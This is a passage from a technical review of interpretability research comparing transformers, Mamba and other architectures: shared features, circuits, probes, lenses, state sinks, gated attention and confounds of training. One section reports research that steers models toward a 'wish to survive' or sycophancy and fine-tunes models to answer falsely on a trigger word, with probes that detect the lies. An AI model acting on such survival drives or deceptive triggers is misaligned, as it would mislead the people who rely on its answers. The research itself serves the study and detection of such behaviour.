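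The three features that failed the threshold responded to formatting. One responded to URL slashes, the hyphen in "K-12" and capital letters inside a foreign phrase, while its closest match in Pythia responded only to line breaks after a time in a table. Nagaraj and colleagues suggest that Mamba's limited state forces it to combine such patterns. But they gave Mamba's autoencoder 12,288 features and Pythia's 32,768, and an autoencoder with fewer features would also have to combine more patterns in each one. The study adds little to the evidence from *Towards Universality*.

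### Similar features that are not equally usable

Two models can both have a feature in one sense but differ in whether the rest of the model can easily use it. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied the starting vectors of the tokens for the numbers 0 to 999, looking for patterns that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. A pattern that repeats every 10, for instance, follows the last digit. They found such patterns in transformers, Mamba, older word-embedding methods and LSTMs, a recurrent design from 1997, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text.

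Fu and colleagues then trained linear probes to read the remainder after dividing a number by T, so that T = 10 gives the last digit. They scored the probes as

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

which is 0% for guessing and 100% for perfect answers. They had trained models of about 300 million parameters on the same text with the same optimizer. For the last digit, κ was 80% in Mamba-2, 72% in the transformer and 70% in Gated DeltaNet, but close to zero in the LSTM, even though its repeating pattern was stronger than the transformer's.

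The average vector for numbers ending in 3 can differ clearly from the average for those ending in 4, which is enough to produce the repeating pattern. But if numbers with the same last digit are scattered widely around their average, the groups overlap and a linear probe can't separate them. This happened in the LSTM, and adding residual connections fixed it. Transformers and current recurrent models all have residual connections, so a linear probe can separate the groups in those models too. Testing only for the repeating pattern would not have distinguished the LSTM from them.

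### The same algorithm in different components

*Towards Universality* also traced how Mamba-130M completes a repeated pattern A B … A with B. Changing the recurrent state affected the answer most in layer 17, less in layer 20, and little in other layers. The convolution in layer 17 combined A and B, and the result entered the state one token after B. At the second A, the model retrieved B from that state. A transformer's induction circuit performs the same two steps using attention heads in two different layers.

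The algorithm is therefore the same at this level of description, but the component types differ. The description is quite general, and part of the agreement comes from the task, because any model that completes patterns it has never seen must somehow connect B with A and find B again. The researchers acknowledge that they compared the circuits by inspection and did not measure their similarity.

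Models can also learn different algorithms when a task allows more than one solution. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) describes two groups of models that track a series of rearrangements of three objects. Models in one group first compute, at around the second layer, whether the rearrangements so far amount to an odd or even number of swaps, which narrows the six possible orders to three. Models in the other group skip this step.

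### Three ways to choose the right name

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) makes the strongest case against universality. It compares two dense transformers, Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, with OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts transformer that uses about a billion parameters per token. In each model, Xu selected groups of attention heads by where they attend, replaced each head's output with its average, and measured the change in accuracy. As a control, Xu did the same with random heads from the same layers.

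All three models ranked the right name above the repeated one in nearly every indirect object identification prompt. The table shows the percentage-point change in how often the right name was the model's top prediction.

| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before removal | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous-token heads removed | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| S-Inhibition heads removed | −33 | −32 | +1 |
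| Name Mover heads removed | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Induction heads removed | −1 | −3 | −1 |

Pythia depends most on previous-token heads, OLMo on S-Inhibition heads, and OLMoE on Name Movers. Removing the previous-token heads has a large effect in Pythia, but general damage to the model does not explain it, because removing the same heads did not change Pythia's accuracy at comparing years.

The models have more in common than their top-ranked groups suggest. S-Inhibition heads contribute in all three. Removing them did almost exactly the same damage in Pythia as in OLMo, and they rank second in Pythia only because another group matters more. In OLMoE, removing them left accuracy unchanged but reduced the average logit gap between the two names from 3.95 to 0.95. Name Movers also matter in Pythia when other heads cannot compensate. Removing them alone slightly helped, but removing them together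 with the S-Inhibition heads cut accuracy to 37.6% and made the model favour the wrong name.

Accuracy is also a poor measure for OLMoE. On about 41% of prompts, its top prediction was neither name but some other word or a punctuation mark. Removing part of the model can therefore change accuracy by making both names more or less likely, without affecting which of the two the model favors.

### How far the 12 results disagree

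Xu repeated the procedure on three more tasks: completing a range of years with a later year, continuing a series such as the days of the week, and recalling which of two people lives in which city. The table shows the leading group of heads for each task and model, and the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Previous-token (−82) | S-Inhibition (−32) | Name Mover (−18) |
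| Later year | Heads that attend to the first year (−69) | None; the first-year heads affect only the logit gap | Previous-token (−6) |
| Next in series | Heads selected for this task (−38) | Heads selected for this task (−81) | Previous-token (−58) |
| Who lives where | Heads selected for this task, without attention sinks (−16) | Previous-token (−32) | Previous-token (−38) |

Xu concludes that no two of the 12 combinations share a primary cause with a comparable effect. The city task is nearly an exception. Removing previous-token heads lowered OLMo's accuracy by 32 points from 79%, and OLMoE's by 38 points from 91%, a relative loss of about 41% for both.

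Some of the other leading groups are uncertain. Xu counts a group of heads as a primary cause only if disrupting it does at least three times as much damage as disrupting random heads. On the series task, disrupting random heads from the same layers lowered scores by an average of 21 points in Pythia and 58 in OLMo, and disrupting the leading groups did only 1.8 and 1.4 times as much damage. In OLMoE, previous-token heads led on the year task by about one point. The clearer results still differ between models, most of all between Pythia and OLMo on names.

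In OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, previous-token heads are the leading type of head on three of four tasks. Xu hypothesizes that mixture-of-experts models rely on these heads for many tasks, which still needs testing on other such models. With only one training run per model, it is also unknown whether retraining the same design would produce the same leading type of head. In an earlier experiment by Xu with six training runs of a small model, the individual induction heads changed from run to run.

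The wording of the prompts could also matter, because Xu used a narrow set of templates for each task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested circuits on variants of the same task within one model, and a circuit found on one variant also explained the other in fewer than half of the pairs. Two models whose circuits differ on one template might therefore have similar circuits on another. Xu's prompts may also be unusual, since GPT-2 small chose the right name on only 57% of them, whereas *All Circuits Lead to Rome* found parts of GPT-2 that scored 100% on the name task.

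Measuring overlap between whole circuits would avoid having to name a single leading group. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits for modular arithmetic in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama are 52% to 82% similar in structure, but warns against calling this universal. Such figures need a baseline, because Li and Subramani found that even circuits for different tasks in the same model can overlap heavily.

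### Comparing how concentrated a function is

Comparisons of concentration are even harder when the architectures have different parts. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (Mohan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested Mamba-130M and GPT-2 Small on nine kinds of fact. Disrupting the parts of Mamba's activations that vary most with its update step raised perplexity for all nine kinds, from 40 to 231 for capital cities. In a similar test on GPT-2 Small, perplexity fell for seven of the nine.

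Mohan and colleagues' comparison of Mamba and GPT-2 gives little reason to think that facts are more concentrated in Mamba. They infer that Mamba stores facts in relatively few overlapping subspaces, but their selection method picked 668 of its 768 subspaces. GPT-2 also has no equivalent of Mamba's update step, so the tests on the two models could not have removed the same thing.

### How the task changes the layer

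In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) reports that the layers where a model represents a changing state depend on the task as well as the architecture. Jiang trained four-layer models with five architectures on three tasks. In the parity task, the model reads zeros and ones and reports whether the number of ones so far is odd. In the ordering task, it tracks three objects as they change places. In the bracket task, it reports how many brackets are open.

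The table shows how well a linear probe could read the answer from the residual stream, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Layers are numbered from 0 to 3.

| Model | Parity, layer 0 | Parity, layer 2 | Ordering, layer 2 | Brackets, layer 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.11 | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.99 |
| Mamba | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| LSTM | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
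| GRU | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.94 |

Jiang describes a reversal between parity and bracket tasks. On parity, the transformer builds up the answer over several layers, while Mamba and the LSTM have most of it only at the end. On brackets, the transformer has the answer almost immediately and the others build it up. The transformer is ahead of both Mamba models on both tasks, so the reversal is only in which architectures build up the answer gradually. The transformer's parity score at layer 2 also ranged from 0.27 to 0.95 over four training runs, and the GRU, another older recurrent design, does not fit the pattern. Jiang treats the reversal as the observation that prompted the study, not as one of its results.

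The task has a much clearer effect. Every design could represent the bracket count far earlier than parity. The number of open brackets is the number opened minus the number closed, so a head that attends evenly to all earlier tokens collects nearly everything the model needs. All four heads in the transformer's first layer did almost exactly this. Parity is harder to get from an average, because a single extra 1 reverses the answer while hardly changing the average.

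The task also changes which components matter within one architecture. Removing Mamba's short convolution lowered accuracy by 12.6 points on the ordering task and 6.8 on parity, but had no significant effect on brackets.

### Where the two cases conflict

Most of the evidence for and against universality concerns different levels of description. *Towards Universality* found shared features and a shared algorithm for induction. Xu found that different types of head dominate the same task across three models, even though all three are transformers. Both findings can be true, because models can represent the same information but use different heads to act on it. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) likewise argues that two circuits can work similarly without having the same structure.

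The two cases conflict on depth. In *Towards Universality*, a feature from layer 4 of Pythia's 12 was most likely to match one around layer 8 of Mamba's 24, and matches fell at the same relative depth throughout. This suggests Mamba is roughly a stretched version of Pythia. But when Jiang fine-tuned the same two models to count open brackets in Python code, probes came within one point of their best accuracy 55% of the way through Pythia and not until 83% of the way through Mamba.

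Fine-tuning is unlikely to be the whole cause. Jiang also probed 1.4-billion-parameter versions of Pythia and Mamba without changing their weights. The number of open brackets was easiest to read about an eighth of the way through Pythia and halfway through Mamba, although this test used only two seeds. The depth at which functions sit may also differ between transformers. *Beyond Patching* (2026) reports that the components shared by many tasks are in early layers of GPT-2 Small but in layers 9 and 10 of Pythia-160M. That evidence is weak, because removing the shared heads in Pythia did no more damage than removing random ones.

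The two findings about Pythia and Mamba could each hold for a different kind of feature. Many of the matched features respond to single tokens, which a model can recognise without combining information from different positions. Counting brackets requires combining that information, which attention and recurrence do differently. *Towards Universality* already has complexity ratings for its features, so researchers could use them to check whether the more complex features also appear at the same relative depth in both models.

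## Which interpretability methods carry over to new architectures

Researchers developed most interpretability tools on transformers. A tool may run on another architecture but give no meaningful answer, or give a wrong one. The logit lens, for example, runs on any model with a residual stream and an output matrix. Even if the words it produces look sensible, the model may not use that information, as with probes, so researchers need a further experiment to check whether the answer is right.

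### Steering, lenses and probes in Mamba and RWKV

*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) tested three methods on the recurrent models Mamba and RWKV. AAAI published it in 2025 as *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?*

The first method was steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its residual stream. To build the vector, Paulo and colleagues used pairs of prompts with the same two-option question. One prompt ended with the answer that shows a behaviour, such as a wish to survive, and the other ended with the opposite answer. The steering vector is the difference between the averages:

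v = mean(h with the behaviour) − mean(h without it)

Steering multiplied the vector v by a number between −3 and 3 and added it at one layer. In a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters, this changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15. In BTLM-3B, a transformer trained on the same text, the largest change was 0.20. Sycophancy hardly changed in either model. These figures come from the best layer for each strength, so steering at a typical layer would have a smaller effect.

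Paulo and colleagues also steered recurrent models through their state, using a vector made by subtracting average states in the same way. Steering the state and the residual stream together had less effect than the sum of their separate effects, possibly because a change to the residual stream already alters what later layers write into their states. In one example, they took the difference between the states for "Use French" and "Write in English" and added it once, just before the reply. RWKV then wrote its whole story in French.

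The second method was the tuned lens, which corrects the logit lens with a matrix A and a vector b for each layer:

P(l) = softmax(W norm(A(l) h(l) + b(l)))

To build a tuned lens, researchers train an affine map for each layer so that the layer's prediction comes as close as possible to the model's final one. In Mamba and RWKV, as in transformers, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer, and its perplexity fell steadily with depth. But in Mamba's earliest layers, both lenses mostly returned the token the model had just read. Mamba uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens, so a vector that has barely changed decodes to its own token. This output is therefore not an early prediction, and it results from the shared matrix rather than the recurrence.

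In the third experiment, Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba and BTLM to answer questions falsely when the prompt mentioned "Bob" and truthfully when it mentioned "Alice". They trained probes on easy Alice questions and tested them on hard Bob questions. The score is the probability that a probe ranks a random true case above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best probe averaged 0.78 in Mamba and 0.75 in BTLM, while Mamba's own answers averaged 0.54. The probes could often tell true from false even when the model answered falsely, although they did no better than chance on squaring numbers.

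One apparent advantage of Mamba over BTLM is probably due to a copying error. In the summary table, a probe trained on contrasting pairs of statements scores 0.76 in Mamba and 0.52 in BTLM, but BTLM's scores on the individual tasks average 0.71.

Paulo and colleagues concluded that these methods largely work without modification. They did not test methods for tracing circuits, which depend more on how computation is distributed across a model's components.

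### Reading the recurrent state

A lens on the residual stream can miss what Mamba carries in its state. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, addressed this with a Jacobian lens. They calculated how a small change in a layer's state s would change the model's final residual vectors, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts to get a matrix J. The lens then decodes J s with the model's own output matrix:

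P = softmax(W norm(J s))

One test of the state lens used prompts that require an unstated intermediate step. In "The US state where the Space Needle is located shares its northern border with", the intermediate concept is Seattle and the answer is Canada. In a Mamba-2 model, the state lens ranked Seattle first in layer 28 from the word "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, Seattle dropped out of the top 100 in every layer while the model processed "its northern border", then returned at the last token.

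In Mamba-2, the state lens recovered intermediate concepts better than the residual lens on all six kinds of task. On order of operations in arithmetic, the state lens scored 0.80 and the residual lens 0.46, where 1 means the concept always ranks first. Combining the two lenses usually worked best, because some concepts appear only in the residual stream. In a question about the month whose birthstone is the emerald, "May" became readable in the residual stream but never entered the state lens's top 100.

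Editing a concept that can be read from a model may not redirect the model's reasoning. When Wang and Reid pushed Mamba-2's state and residual stream towards a new word, the word entered the top five predictions in 333 of 335 trials. On two-step questions, however, the models often produced the inserted concept instead of the answer that follows from it. For example, if a question asks for a scientist's first name and the edit replaces Einstein with Newton, a model may output "Newton" instead of "Isaac". In Mamba-3, editing only the state gave the right new answer in 16 of 90 trials, while editing the state and the residual stream together never did.

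Mohan and colleagues steered Mamba by taking activations that vary strongly with its update step and multiplying them by 2 or 5. They report an average improvement of 8.27% across seven state space models and six benchmarks, but their figures for individual tests conflict. In the text, the largest gain is 17.5%, on the instruction-following benchmark IFEval, while another table shows 72.5% accuracy on IFEval both with and without steering.

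### Sparse autoencoders for matrix-shaped memory

Sparse autoencoders face a more basic obstacle in recurrent states. Their features are usually vectors, which can't replace the matrix k vᵀ that each token writes into the state of a Gated DeltaNet layer. *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) therefore makes each feature an outer product of two vectors, like the write itself. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, such a feature needs 256 numbers, compared with 16,384 for an unrestricted matrix.

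Young tested the features by replacing one of the model's writes with the best-matching feature. At 92.4% of the positions tested, this kept the model's predictions closer to the original than deleting the write did. In a small Mamba-2 model, it did so at 88.1% of positions.

Beating deletion is a fairly easy test, however, and the features are useful but often incomplete replacements. In layer 9 of the Qwen model, the median change in the predictions fell from 1.09 with deletion to 0.40 with the feature, but in layer 1 it fell only from 2.82 to 2.07. In the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, the replacement test did no better than chance.

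Young also steered the model by writing a chosen direction into its state at three consecutive tokens, with three times the strength of the model's own writes. Words that the model had ranked between 100th and 1,000th then appeared in every continuation, up from a third. The same edits failed in Mamba-2. Paulo and colleagues had steered Mamba and RWKV through their states two years earlier, although Young believes the later work was the first to steer a model through such a memory.

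### The state sink in Mamba

A method can also produce a clear, repeatable result that supports a mistaken conclusion. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (Jiang and Zhang, 2026) shows this for the *state sink*, a tendency of Mamba's gates to respond strongly to line breaks and to the token that marks the start of a text. The gate, Δ, is the number that controls how strongly each token overwrites the state.

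The probe uses a simple threshold, not a trained classifier. For each head, it takes the average input to Δ over start tokens and subtracts the average over ordinary tokens, then does the same for line breaks, punctuation and spaces before words. A head counts as a start specialist if only the difference for start tokens exceeds the threshold. In Mamba-2 with 2.7 billion parameters, 254 heads qualified, about 5% of the total.

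Removing these heads did great damage. Jiang and Zhang measured it in nats, the unit of a loss that uses natural logarithms:

loss = −ln(probability of the right token)

A 1-nat rise in loss divides the probability of the right token by e, about 2.7. When Jiang and Zhang removed the specialists' output, the loss on the first eight tokens rose by 1.73 nats, which divides that probability by about 5.6. When the next token was a line break, the loss rose by 7.32 nats, which divides it by about 1,500.

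Removing the specialists also left the model unable to retrieve a hidden fact from a text of 1,024 tokens. It succeeded in all 30 trials when intact and in none without them. Removing the same number of random heads, or of other heads with similarly large gate values, did not have this effect.

These 254 heads may not be the circuit for handling the start of a text. A second probe, which picked the same number of heads by how strongly they activate, found an almost entirely different set, and removing that set did at least as much damage. The two sets shared only 13 heads, about as many as two random sets of this size would share among the model's 5,120 heads.

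Jiang and Zhang then checked whether the shared heads explained everything. The table shows how much more the loss rose, in nats, than it did when they removed the same number of random heads.

| Model and tokens predicted | Specialists | Most active heads | Specialists, shared heads left in | Most active, shared heads left in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, first eight | +0.81 | +3.22 | −1.11 | +2.01 |
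| 1.3B, line breaks | +1.76 | +8.24 | −1.29 | +3.53 |
| 2.7B, first eight | +1.70 | +2.40 | +0.82 | −0.16 |
| 2.7B, line breaks | +6.79 | +7.34 | +6.58 | +1.68 |

Only the last row shows two sets that share no heads and both matter more than random heads. For the first eight tokens in the larger model, the second set's effect depends on the 13 shared heads. In the smaller model, removing the specialists did less harm than removing random heads when the 11 shared heads stayed in place, so the first probe had largely missed the heads that matter most. Every row shows that one probe had not found the whole circuit, but the results don't always reveal two interchangeable circuits.

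### Disturbing the gate instead of the output

If the specialists matter because of how their gates respond to the start of a text, disturbing the gates should do similar damage. Jiang and Zhang tested this by zeroing the gate and by holding it at its median. The table gives the rise in loss in nats, this time compared with the intact model.

| Model and tokens predicted | Gate zeroed | Gate at its median | Output removed |
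|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 2.8B, first eight | +1.71 | +0.39 | +1.87 |
| Mamba-1 2.8B, line breaks | +0.03 | +3.03 | +0.62 |
| Mamba-2 2.7B, first eight | +0.03 | +0.03 | +1.73 |
| Mamba-2 2.7B, line breaks | +0.16 | +0.16 | +7.32 |

In both sizes of Mamba-2, disturbing the gate raised the loss by at most 0.16 nats, while removing the same heads' output raised it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. The probe found important heads, but the gate signal it used to find them contributes little to their importance. Removing a head's output also removes everything the head does besides gating.

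In Mamba-1, where each channel has its own gate, zeroing the gates did nearly as much damage to the first eight tokens as removing the output. Jiang and Zhang conclude that the probe tracks the cause better in Mamba-1 than in Mamba-2. But they zeroed the gates differently in the two models. In Mamba-1, they set Δ itself to zero, so the channel wrote nothing to its state. In Mamba-2, they zeroed only the part of Δ that depends on the token, so the head still wrote to its state because of a learned constant.

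Holding the gate at its median should be a fairer comparison than zeroing. In Mamba-1, this raised the loss on the first eight tokens by only 0.39, about a fifth of the effect of removing the output. The architectures still differ, but by less than the zeroing test suggests. Removing other Mamba-1 channels with similarly large gate values also destroyed retrieval, so the specialists are not its only important channels.

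### Whether the shared gate is the cause

Jiang and Zhang suggest that Mamba-2 spreads work over overlapping sets of heads because all the channels in a head share one gate. If some channels handle the start of a text and others handle line breaks, a single gate has to serve both, so no head handles just one kind of token. They predict the same problem in any design where each gate controls more than one unit of computation.

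When Mamba-1's channels were grouped at random into units of up to 64 and the probe was applied to each group's average, the share of start specialists stayed at about 29%, compared with 5% in Mamba-2. Measuring larger units therefore does not by itself produce Mamba-2's pattern. But the two models also differ in state size and training data, so a proper test would train two models that differ only in whether channels share a gate.

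A shared gate also can't be the only cause of non-unique circuits, because *All Circuits Lead to Rome* found nearly disjoint circuits for the name task in GPT-2, which has no such gate. Jiang and Zhang's practical advice therefore also applies to models without a shared gate. They suggest finding the components again with a different kind of probe, then ablating those that appear in only one of the two sets, which takes only two more runs.

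### Attention sinks and gated attention

The state sink is named after the attention sink, a pattern in which many transformer heads attend mostly to the first token. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so they can't all be low even when no token is useful. Mamba's gates don't have to sum to one, so the two sinks have different causes.

A gate on the head's output gives a transformer another way to do nothing. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiplied each head's output by numbers between 0 and 1 that depend on the current token's vector x:

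headᵢ′ = σ(Gᵢ x) ⊗ headᵢ

The table compares versions of a 15-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. It shows the average share of attention on the first token and the average of the largest activation in each layer.

| Gate | Attention on first token | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 |
| Separate for each head | 4.8% | 94 |
| Shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 |
| On the values, before attention combines them | 29.7% | 125 |
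| The same for every token | 36.4% | 471 |

Giving each attention head its own gate removed most of the attention sink, but sharing one gate across heads left much of it, presumably because heads need to switch off at different times. Gating the values removed most of the extreme activations but left a large sink, so a sink does not require extreme activations.

The gate changes how researchers should read attention patterns. Suppose a head puts 90% of its attention on a token with the value (2, 4), and nothing else contributes. Without a gate, its output is (1.8, 3.6). With gate values of 0.5 and 0, the output is (0.9, 0), although the attention pattern is identical. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) notes that the gate acts differently on each token and each feature, so no single correction to the attention weights can account for it. In Qiu and colleagues' best model, the gate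 values averaged 0.116, so judging by the attention pattern alone would greatly overstate what most heads write.

A learned term in the softmax can have a similar effect. If the term b competes with the scores s for attention but carries no value, each ordinary weight shrinks by the factor

g = Σ exp(s) / (exp(b) + Σ exp(s)) = σ(ln Σ exp(s) − b)

*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that adding exp(b) to the softmax denominator is the same as multiplying the head's output by a gate. If Σ exp(s) is 1 and exp(b) is 9, the head's output is a tenth of what it would be without the added term. With this kind of gate, researchers can see the reduction in the attention weights if they don't rescale the weights to sum to one.

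*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes these gates in the full-attention layers of Qwen3.5, and *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) describes them in Kimi K3's global layers. Rizwan and colleagues could not reproduce the gate's effect in models of about one million parameters, but results at that size are weak evidence about much larger models. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that gating removes sinks across several architectures, though how it does so during training remains poorly understood.

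Even without a gate, a head with an attention sink may still be passing on information. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) found two kinds of sink in image transformers. In some heads the sink token's value is close to zero, so attending to it adds almost nothing. In others the value has a normal size, and the head copies the same information to every position. The two kinds have similar attention patterns but can be told apart by the size of the value. Adding gates removed the sinks that do nothing and increased the number that spread information. The paper did not test language models, where each token can attend only to earlier ones.

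### What each method assumes

Each of these failures comes from an assumption that held in the models researchers developed the method for. Layer patching, for instance, works best when the steps of a computation happen in different layers, but Mamba can pair a key with its value and retrieve the value within a single layer. Patching one place at a time can also miss interactions in any architecture. In tests on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, Kadu and colleagues found that patching two connected places together made the predicted interaction more than ten times as visible in 171 of 185 runs.

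Some obstacles are only practical. Nagaraj and colleagues found no robust public sparse autoencoder for Mamba's middle layers, so they had to train their own. Mohan and colleagues calculated a substitute for attention patterns in Mamba by multiplying out the recurrence to find how much each earlier token contributes to the current output.

| Method | What it assumes | Design that breaks it | Known repair |
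|---|---|---|---|
| Head ablation | Each head is a separate unit | Grouped-query attention, where removing a KV head disables several query heads; Mamba-2, where a head's channels share a gate | Remove query heads one at a time; in Mamba-2, find heads with two probes and remove the parts that do not overlap |
| Attention patterns | The weights show what a head writes | Gated attention; recurrent layers, which have no attention weights | Include the values and the gate; calculate equivalent weights from the recurrence |
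| Layer patching | Steps happen in different layers, and a layer acts as one unit | Mamba, which can do several steps in one layer; mixture-of-experts layers | Patch inside the layer, or patch single experts |
| Probes | The signal a probe reads is what makes a component matter | Mamba-2 heads, whose gates matter much less than their output | Intervene on the signal and on the output separately |
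| Lenses | One residual stream holds the information, in a form the output matrix can decode | Recurrent states; models with several residual streams | A Jacobian lens on the state; for several streams, no standard way to combine them |
| Sparse autoencoders | The model's updates are vectors | Recurrent layers that write matrices | Matrix-shaped features, so far reliable only in small models |

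## Whether architecture or training causes the differences

Even when a method works equally well on two models, it can show only that they differ, not why, because their developers have usually changed many things at once. The claim that a design causes a function to sit in a certain place is counterfactual. It means that the function would sit elsewhere if developers had trained the same model on the same data with only that design changed.

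Let L be a measurement such as the layer where recall happens or the number of heads a task needs. It depends on the architecture A, the training T and the random seed s, which sets the starting weights and often the order of the data. The effect of replacing design A₀ with A₁ is

mean over s of L(A₁, T, s) − mean over s of L(A₀, T, s)

A comparison of two public models instead measures

L(A₁, T₁, s₁) − L(A₀, T₀, s₀)

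which also includes the effects of different training and of chance.

Keeping T the same takes some judgement. Okpekpe and Orvieto found that Mamba learns associative recall only within a narrow range of learning rates, so using a single learning rate for every design could leave one of them badly trained. Trying several learning rates for each design and keeping the best is fairer. The effect of an architectural choice can also depend on T, since sharing keys and values might move a function when a model trains on one dataset but not on another.

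### What else differs in the main comparisons

Venkatesh acknowledges that Pythia and Qwen2.5 differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe as well as in attention, and that only matched models with and without grouped-query attention, which shares keys and values among query heads, could isolate its effect. Venkatesh still calls it the simplest explanation. But simplicity is a poor reason to ignore the other differences, which are known to exist.

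The two designs differ in depth and head count as well as in sharing. Pythia-1.4B has 24 layers of 16 heads, while Qwen2.5-1.5B has 28 layers of 12 query heads. The families also received different prompt formats on the factual recall task. The tokenizer could directly affect where a function is located, because it determines how many tokens a name is split into and therefore how many early attention must combine.

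Lu and colleagues make a similar admission about their comparison of Qwen3 and Mixtral.

### What the Llama models rule out

Sharing keys and values does not by itself explain why Qwen depends on early attention to recall facts. Choe and colleagues found that two Llama models that also share keys and values, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-1B, rely mainly on early feed-forward layers.

Sharing KV heads could still contribute if it matters only when many query heads share each one. Four query heads share each KV head in Llama-3.1-8B, and six do in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Llama-3.2-3B is evidence against this idea, because its recall fell sharply when Choe and colleagues knocked out early attention, even though only three query heads share each of its KV heads. Early attention also contributed in GPT-2 Large, which doesn't share KV heads.

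Choe and colleagues looked at possible architectural causes one at a time, so they could not rule out a combination. They suggest that the pattern comes from interactions among design choices, training objectives and optimisation. Their results on the DeepSeek distillations make late training an unlikely cause. But each distilled model inherited its base model's architecture and pretraining, so these results cannot separate the effects of those two.

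The Llama results concern only where recall happens. To test Venkatesh's claim about how many heads a function needs, researchers would have to remove heads from Llama in the same way and count the query heads removed.

### Better-matched comparisons

The table orders four kinds of comparison from the least to the most able to isolate a design.

| Comparison | What stays the same | What else could explain a difference |
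|---|---|---|
| Different public families | The task, and sometimes the approximate size | Data, tokenizer, recipe and other design choices |
| Near-matched pairs | The developer and much of the design | The amount and mix of training data |
| A trained model converted to another design | The original training and many of the weights | Locations inherited from the original model, and the extra training |
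| Models trained from scratch on the same data | Data, tokenizer and training settings | Chance, unless researchers train several seeds |

OLMo and OLMoE differ in training as well as architecture. OLMoE trained on about 5 trillion tokens, roughly twice as many as OLMo-7B, and its data mixture was newer. The extra training could explain some of the gap that Herbst and colleagues attributed to routing.

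Ma and colleagues describe DeepSeek-MoE-16B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite as a controlled pair. Both route each token to six of 64 experts and balance the load in the same way, but V2-Lite uses multi-head latent attention where the older model uses multi-head attention. The researchers spread the experts over 16 GPUs and used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly the GPUs received tokens. On Wikipedia text, the coefficient was 0.245 for V2-Lite and 0.105 for DeepSeek-MoE-16B, and they attributed the difference to attention.

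They then swapped the two models' routers. V2-Lite's coefficient moved only from 0.335 to 0.343, and the older model's from 0.275 to 0.263. The imbalance therefore depends mainly on the vectors that enter the router. But training data shapes those vectors as much as attention does. DeepSeek trained the older model on 2 trillion tokens and V2-Lite on 5.7 trillion.

When Ma and colleagues instead trained both designs briefly from random weights on Wikipedia text, the coefficients ended at 0.081 and 0.054. This gap is about a fifth of the released models' gap, most of which must therefore have developed during their full pretraining. Latent attention or the different data could have produced it gradually. The coefficient measures only how evenly the load is spread, so comparing even a perfectly matched pair would not show which experts perform a given function.

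Conversion avoids the problem of different pretraining data, but the new model starts from what the original model learned. Llamba's retrieval heads are in the same two layers as those of Llama, which it was trained to imitate. In the distilled hybrid with 20 attention heads, the developers chose which heads would keep attention. A function that stays in place after conversion may therefore be there only because it was there in the original model. A function that moves is more informative, as in DiffuGPT-m, where the recall site shifted from the last token of the subject to the first. However, that conversion changed both the training objective and the direction of attention, so either could have caused the shift.

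### Training different designs on the same data

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained transformers and three kinds of recurrent model from scratch on artificial tasks. Each model trained on the same data in the same order for the same number of steps, and Allen-Zhu kept the best result from several learning rates.

At first, Mamba-2 did much better than gated linear attention, a simpler recurrent design. But Mamba-2 contains a short convolution, and this version of gated linear attention did not. Without the convolution, Mamba-2 fell to about the level of the simpler design. Allen-Zhu then added *Canon layers*, which mix each token's vector with those of the three tokens before it:

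h′(t) = h(t) + w₀ ⊗ h(t) + w₁ ⊗ h(t − 1) + w₂ ⊗ h(t − 2) + w₃ ⊗ h(t − 3)

With these layers, gated linear attention matched or outperformed the original Mamba-2. Anyone who compared only the original models could have credited Mamba-2's state update with an advantage that came mostly from its convolution. Training models on identical data is therefore not enough to identify what causes a difference between them if their designs differ in several parts.

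Two large differences remained after every model had Canon layers. The recurrent models stored about 40% more knowledge per parameter, while the transformers could follow chains of links two to four times as long through a text. Allen-Zhu interprets such results as differences in how fast each design learns within a fixed training budget, since longer training might close the gaps. The experiments are good evidence that design affects what a model learns to do, but they measured abilities and did not locate the components responsible.

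Arora and colleagues came closest to testing the counterfactual for location. When they removed Mamba's convolution, retrieval took place across two layers instead of one. The evidence that training matters is equally direct. Lee and colleagues strengthened the recurrent route in Qwen3.5-4B by changing the training objective, without changing the model's design. Architecture and training therefore both cause differences, and the size of each effect has to be measured separately for every comparison.

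### How much changes between random seeds

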